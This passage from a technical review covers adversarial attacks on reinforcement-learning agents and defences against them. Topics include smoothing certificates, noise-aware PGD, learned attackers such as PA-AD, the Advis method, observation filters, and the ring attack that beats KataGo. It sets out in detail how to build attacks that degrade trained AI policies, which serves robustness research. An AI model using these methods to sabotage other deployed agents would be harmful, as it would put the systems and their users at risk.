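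Longer episodes make certification harder because each sample takes longer and an adversary with a per-step limit gets a larger total budget. At the speeds that Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 episodes take a little over an hour for one-round Pong, nearly four hours for Freeway, and 11 to 13 hours for a full game of Pong, which is about as long as it took to train the agent.

### The size of the certified policies

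The Atari agents of Wang and colleagues have about 1.7 million adjustable weights and choose each action based on four images, which total 28,224 pixel values. The Atari agents of Kumar and colleagues use the same kind of network. The certification procedure uses only the agent's scores, so it would also apply to a much larger network. Each episode would take longer to run, but the difficult requirements would still be that the agent perform reliably under noise and that its episodes be short enough to keep the adversary's budget small.

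Every task that Kumar, Sun, Wang and their colleagues certified is a simulation. Certifying a physical robot directly would require running it thousands of times under the same conditions. At five minutes each, 10,000 runs would take about 35 days of continuous operation, and wear could change the robot's behaviour during the test. Sampling in a simulator is much easier, but the certificate then applies only to the simulated robot. Extending it to the real robot would require showing separately that the real robot, acting on noisy observations, succeeds at least as often as the simulated one.

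## Attack experiments against defended policies

An attack experiment gives only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case reward, and how informative the bound is depends on the attacker. In a fair test, the attacker knows everything about the defence except its future random numbers. It optimises its attack against the complete defended agent, including any noise or filter between the observation and the policy. If the attack budget is shared across an episode, the attacker can also choose when to use it.

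### Waiting for a costly mistake

Kumar and colleagues designed an attack for an episode budget. At every step it does the following:

1. It lists the actions whose Q-value, given the true observation, is at least a threshold $\lambda$ below that of the best action.
2. For each of these actions, it follows the gradient in small steps until the agent would choose that action, and stops there to save budget.
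3. Of the actions it can cause with the remaining budget, it picks the one with the lowest Q-value. If it can't cause any of them, it leaves the observation alone.

Suppose that in one-round Pong the Q-values are 0.9 for up, 0.7 for stay and 0.2 for down, and that $\lambda=0.3$. The attacker ignores "stay" because switching to it would lower the Q-value by only 0.2, which is less than $\lambda$. If the attacker has a budget of 0.5 and can make the agent go down with a perturbation of length 0.3, it attacks and has $\sqrt{0.5^2-0.3^2}=0.4$ left for later.

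A low threshold wastes budget on minor mistakes, while a high one may never trigger an attack. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried several thresholds for each task and reported results for the most damaging one at each budget, usually averaged over 1,000 episodes. The attack worked well on undefended agents.

To attack a smoothed agent, Kumar and colleagues averaged the Q-values over 128 noisy copies of the observation. The attacker knew the defence, including the noise the agent had already added to earlier frames in its memory, and could choose when to act. The smoothed agents still scored well above what their certificates guaranteed. The researchers say they can't tell whether the certificates are too pessimistic or the attack is too weak.

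They point out that a smoothed agent is hard to attack partly because it acts on a single noisy copy of its observation. Even if the attacker makes the wrong action look best on average, the noise the agent draws can still lead it to the right one. To see how this could weaken the attack, suppose the agent makes a mistake whenever its noisy observation crosses a flat boundary at distance $\sigma$. Without an attack, this happens 16% of the time. An attacker that pushes the observation exactly to the boundary shifts it by $\sigma$ but raises the chance of a mistake to only 50%.

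Smaller pushes would be more efficient in this example. A push of $\sigma/2$ raises the chance of a mistake from 16% to 31%, and the attacker can make four of them in place of one push of $\sigma$. If the four steps matter equally, that adds 0.6 expected mistakes, compared with 0.34 for the single push. The attack of Kumar and colleagues never uses partial pushes, because it either crosses the boundary of the averaged Q-values or does nothing. A stronger attack is therefore probably possible, although this example doesn't show how much of the gap it would close.

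### Attacks that include the noise

Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in earlier tests of smoothed Q-learning agents. Those tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the observation in the most harmful direction while keeping the total change within a limit. Ordinary PGD computes its gradients at the clean observation, which a smoothed agent never receives. Their version, which they call a smoothed attack, adds Gaussian noise to the observation before computing the gradient and also backpropagates through the agent's denoiser.

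They compared the two versions on S-DQN, their own smoothed agent, with a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel at every step:

| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

Accounting for the noise in the attack raised the average loss from 23.6% to 61.8% on a normalised scale, but the effect varied widely between games. The Freeway agent, which the ordinary attack barely affected, could lose four fifths of its score to the noise-aware one, while the Pong agent withstood both.

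Sun and colleagues used the stronger version on all their smoothed Q-learning agents. With no attack, an undefended agent scored 1.00 on the normalised scale and S-DQN scored 0.99. At the 0.05 limit, their scores fell to 0 and 0.38. RadialDQN, an agent trained to keep its loss low over a range of perturbations, fell from 0.93 to 0.21 under ordinary PGD. Building S-DQN on RadialDQN gave the best result, 0.74. An ordinary agent that received smoothing noise only after training scored 0 at every attack strength tested, down to 0.01 per pixel.

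These budgets are far outside the range of the certificates. On an $84\times84$ image, changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.2, or $42\,\sigma$ for the noise used in Pong and Freeway, and the attacker can repeat it at every step. Even the 0.01 limit allows $8.4\,\sigma$ per step. The attacks therefore don't contradict any certificate, and S-DQN's remaining score at these budgets is supported only by experiment.

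### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Gradient attacks usually look only one step ahead. Wang and colleagues describe two common kinds. One pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, and the other changes the agent's preferences among its actions as much as possible. But a large change of action may be harmless, and a small one may lead to a fall many steps later.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen, Boning and Hsieh (2021) trained a neural network to attack an agent by choosing false observations, taking later consequences into account. They kept the agent's policy fixed, which makes the search for the best attack an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

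They also used the attacker to train the agent. In alternating training, the attacker learns to beat the current agent, the agent learns to cope with that attacker, and the cycle repeats. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, note that training the second network roughly doubles the computation. The attacker must also choose a value for every coordinate of the observation, which would be 7,056 values per step for a typical Atari image.

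*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) made the attacker's task easier. Its attacker, PA-AD, learns only which action to push the agent towards. A gradient calculation then finds a perturbation that pushes the agent towards that action. In a game with six possible actions, the learned part of the attacker chooses among six options at each step, however large the image is.

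Neither approach is always the stronger. Sun and colleagues (the 2024 group) tested PPO agents on two simulated walking tasks with four attacks. The first makes the largest possible change to the action, the second uses a separately learned estimate of future reward, and the last two are the learned attackers of 2021 and 2022. The table gives average normalised rewards:

| Agent | No attack | Largest action change | Learned reward estimate | 2021 attacker | PA-AD |
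|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| S-PPO | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| S-PPO with alternating training | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| S-PPO with a penalty on changes of action | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Tested against only the first attack, S-PPO would have appeared to keep most of its reward. The 2021 attacker lowered the upper bound on S-PPO's worst-case reward from 0.80 to 0.23. Alternating training raised the score against that attacker to 0.84, but the agent still fell to 0.45 under a different attack. The agent in the last row started with a lower reward but kept much more of it in its worst test.

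A learned attacker can also be weaker than a simple one. In Freeway, the version of PA-AD that accounted for the noise reduced S-DQN's score to 13.0, while the noisy version of PGD reduced it to 6.6. PA-AD can in principle plan ahead, but training may not find the best plan.

### Thousands of attackers per agent

The strength of a learned attacker depends heavily on its training settings, such as learning rates. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 different settings against each of six defended agents, and the most damaging 5% (about 22 settings) overlapped little between agents. Settings that work well against one defence may therefore work badly against another, and reusing them can make the second defence look stronger than it is.

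They therefore trained 2,328 attackers against every agent, compared with between 30 and about 200 in most earlier work. The attackers were 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of the 2021 attacker and 432 that used a learned estimate of future reward. Testing six training methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task, without counting the search for good training settings. These are the rewards without an attack and under the most damaging attacker, on three simulated movement tasks:

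| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes of action (SA-Reg) | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Low loss over a range of perturbations (Radial) | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Alternating training, 2021 attacker | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| Alternating training, PA-AD | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
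| Extra network that estimates worst-case reward (WocaR) | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Adversarial importance sampling (Advis) | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

The two HalfCheetah agents that perform best without an attack perform worst under attack. Alternating training left agents vulnerable to attackers they had not trained against, as it did in the S-PPO experiment.

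Advis, the method Andam and colleagues propose, estimates the effect of an attack from runs without attacks. It computes how far any permitted perturbation could shift the agent's action probabilities, then reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely its actions would be under the worst shift. Suppose a run earned 100 through three good actions, each with probability 0.8, and an attack could lower each probability to 0.6. Its weight is $(0.6/0.8)^3\approx0.42$, so it contributes about 42 instead of 100. Training then favours policies whose reweighted rewards stay high.

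The weights capture damage that builds up over several steps, but they become useless over long runs because $0.75^{100}$ is practically zero. Advis therefore works with short sections of each run and gradually increases the attack strength during training. It requires no extra runs and no second network.

Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it led Radial by only 83 points, far less than the variation in either result. On Walker2d its worst-case reward had a standard deviation of 1,463, and each method had only three training runs. SA-Reg also does better than Advis on Walker2d when the average covers more than the worst 2% of attackers. Without attacks, Advis earned about a quarter less than the best reward on Hopper and Walker2d.

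Andam and colleagues trained new attackers against each defended agent, which makes this a much fairer test than most. But they also used the full set of attackers to choose each method's final settings, which may make the reported minimums slightly too high. Their search over 2,328 attackers covers only three types.

### Defences that do more harm than the attack

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) is a benchmark that tested filters that process each observation just before it reaches the policy. It combined six agents with three attacks and a range of filters, over 115,200 episodes. The tasks were LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and Highway, a driving simulator. The scores below are averages over attack strengths from 0 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the agent's performance with no attack and no filter. DQN is deep Q-learning, and SAC is a method for continuous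 actions.

| Agent and attack | No filter | Average of last 3 observations | Coarse rounding | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, one gradient step | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander SAC, ten-step PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway SAC, ten-step PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The attack detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean. In Highway, the attack did no measurable damage to the SAC agent, but the detector cut the agent's reward by more than 80%. Averaging helped in LunarLander but halved the reward in Highway, perhaps because old positions are misleading when other cars are moving. Adding a little Gaussian noise lowered the scores of both LunarLander agents in the table under all three attacks, but these agents had not been trained with noise, unlike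 those of Kumar and colleagues.

The attacker was not re-optimised against the filters. In the software of Mohan and colleagues, the attack uses the gradients of the undefended policy, and the filter then changes the result. The low scores for the detector and outlier clipping are still evidence against those filters, since a better attacker could only lower them. The improvement from averaging is less certain, because an attacker that knew about the filter could repeat the same perturbation for three steps. That perturbation would pass through the average at full strength, while one that appears in a single observation shrinks to a third.

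Other results also suggest that the attacks were weak. On the LunarLander DQN agent, a single gradient step did more damage than ten-step PGD with the same limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists such a reversal as a warning sign that a classifier's evaluation is unreliable. It is weaker evidence for an agent, because the attack maximises an error at each step rather than the loss of reward. The Highway agent trained with PPO scored exactly 1.000 in every combination in the published results. It may have been ignoring its observations, in which case its perfect score is little evidence of robustness in driving.

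### Adjusting the attack during training

An agent trained against attacks may learn nothing if the attacks are too strong, and gain little robustness if they are too weak. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, adjusts the attack strength to the situation. The attack should be mild on a narrow bridge, where a small error can end the run, but it can be stronger in an open field, where the agent can recover from much larger errors.

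The method sets a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the reward must remain achievable. Let $Q$ be the expected future reward without attacks and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the expected future reward under the strongest attack. The attack must leave at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

With $Q=100$, $Q_{\text{worst}}=20$ and $\alpha=0.6$, the agent must still be able to earn 68. A separate network learns to predict the reward for each state and attack strength. The method uses these predictions to aim for the strongest attack that meets the condition, with some random variation. The network keeps learning as the agent improves.

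On HalfCheetah, agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well only against attacks of about that strength. Training against attacks of random strengths worked over a wider range. The reward-preserving method with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still at every non-zero strength tested, and it kept more reward when there was no attack.

The attacker here adapts to the agent mainly during training. The main test uses a gradient attack based on the agent's value estimates, which is the same type of attack the agent met in training. The attack has the same strength at every step instead of targeting critical moments, and the experimenters didn't use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the finished agent. The paper reports similar trends for other attack methods, but the main results mostly show that the agent can withstand a type of attack it trained on at strengths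 it didn't train on.

### Switching policies during deployment

The defences described so far keep the policy fixed after training. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) let the defender adapt too. They train a small set of policies suited to different attackers, because a policy trained for the strongest attack often earns less reward when the attack is weak or absent. During deployment, the agent uses one policy per episode. A bandit algorithm chooses the next policy based on the rewards from earlier episodes, balancing trying each policy against repeating the best one so far.

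The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the total reward the agent earns and what the best single policy in the set would have earned against the same attacks. For a standard bandit algorithm with $K$ policies, $T$ episodes and rewards between 0 and 1, regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{K\,T\ln K}.$$

With five policies and 1,000 episodes, the regret bound is about 90, or 0.09 per episode, ignoring constants. With 10,000 episodes, it falls to about 0.03 per episode. The set of policies has to be small because, as Liu and colleagues prove, low regret is impossible in general if the defender tries to compete with every policy in a continuous class.

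An agent can have low regret and still earn little reward. If the best policy in the set averages only 0.3 under attack, the guaranteed average after 1,000 episodes is about 0.21. The agent also needs time to learn which policy works, which is a serious drawback if one failed episode could destroy a robot. Regret compares the agent with the best single policy on the attacks that occurred, but an attacker that reacts to the agent's choices might have behaved differently if the agent had used that policy throughout.

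Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated movement tasks against several attackers, including the learned attackers of 2021 and 2022. To test whether the defender could keep up with a changing attack, they also used attackers that changed their behaviour in a preset way, either periodically or at random. A harder test would use an attacker trained against the defender's switching rule, which could learn to change tactics just as the defender settles on a policy.

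### Opponents inside the game

An attacker that controls another player may not need to alter observations. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained such opponents by trial and error to beat a fixed victim policy in games between two simulated humanoid robots. In one game, the victim has to run past its opponent. The trained opponent often won by collapsing on the ground and moving its limbs strangely, after which the victim lost its balance without being touched.

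The victim did much better against this opponent when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, which suggests that the strange movements themselves caused the failure. Retraining the victim against the opponent also helped, but only until the researchers trained a new opponent against the retrained victim.

The best-known example is the attack by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo to prevent this and trained a new attacker, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

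The new attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

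Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, training new attackers against each defended version:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions with such rings to its training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training between attackers and KataGo | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

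Some of the defences worked against the earlier attackers, so a test with only those attackers would have made the defences look successful. The new attackers mostly used variations on the same attack, surrounding a ring. KataGo had therefore learned to recognise particular versions of the attack but not the general principle, even after nine rounds of training. The win rates of 78% to 91% are lower bounds on how often an attacker can beat each defended policy, since further training might produce a stronger attacker.

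A certificate for observation attacks gives no protection against opponents like these. KataGo receives only correct observations, so the attacker uses none of the perturbation budget. The same would be true if a smoothed robot faced an opponent that lies on the ground. Suppose the robot wins 99% of its games against an ordinary opponent. Policy smoothing then guarantees that it wins at least 91% of them under any observation attack with budget $B=\sigma$. But that guarantee is calculated from the success rate against the ordinary opponent, which no longer applies when the opponent changes. The defender could measure the rate again with the new opponent, but the resulting certificate would cover only that opponent's way of playing.
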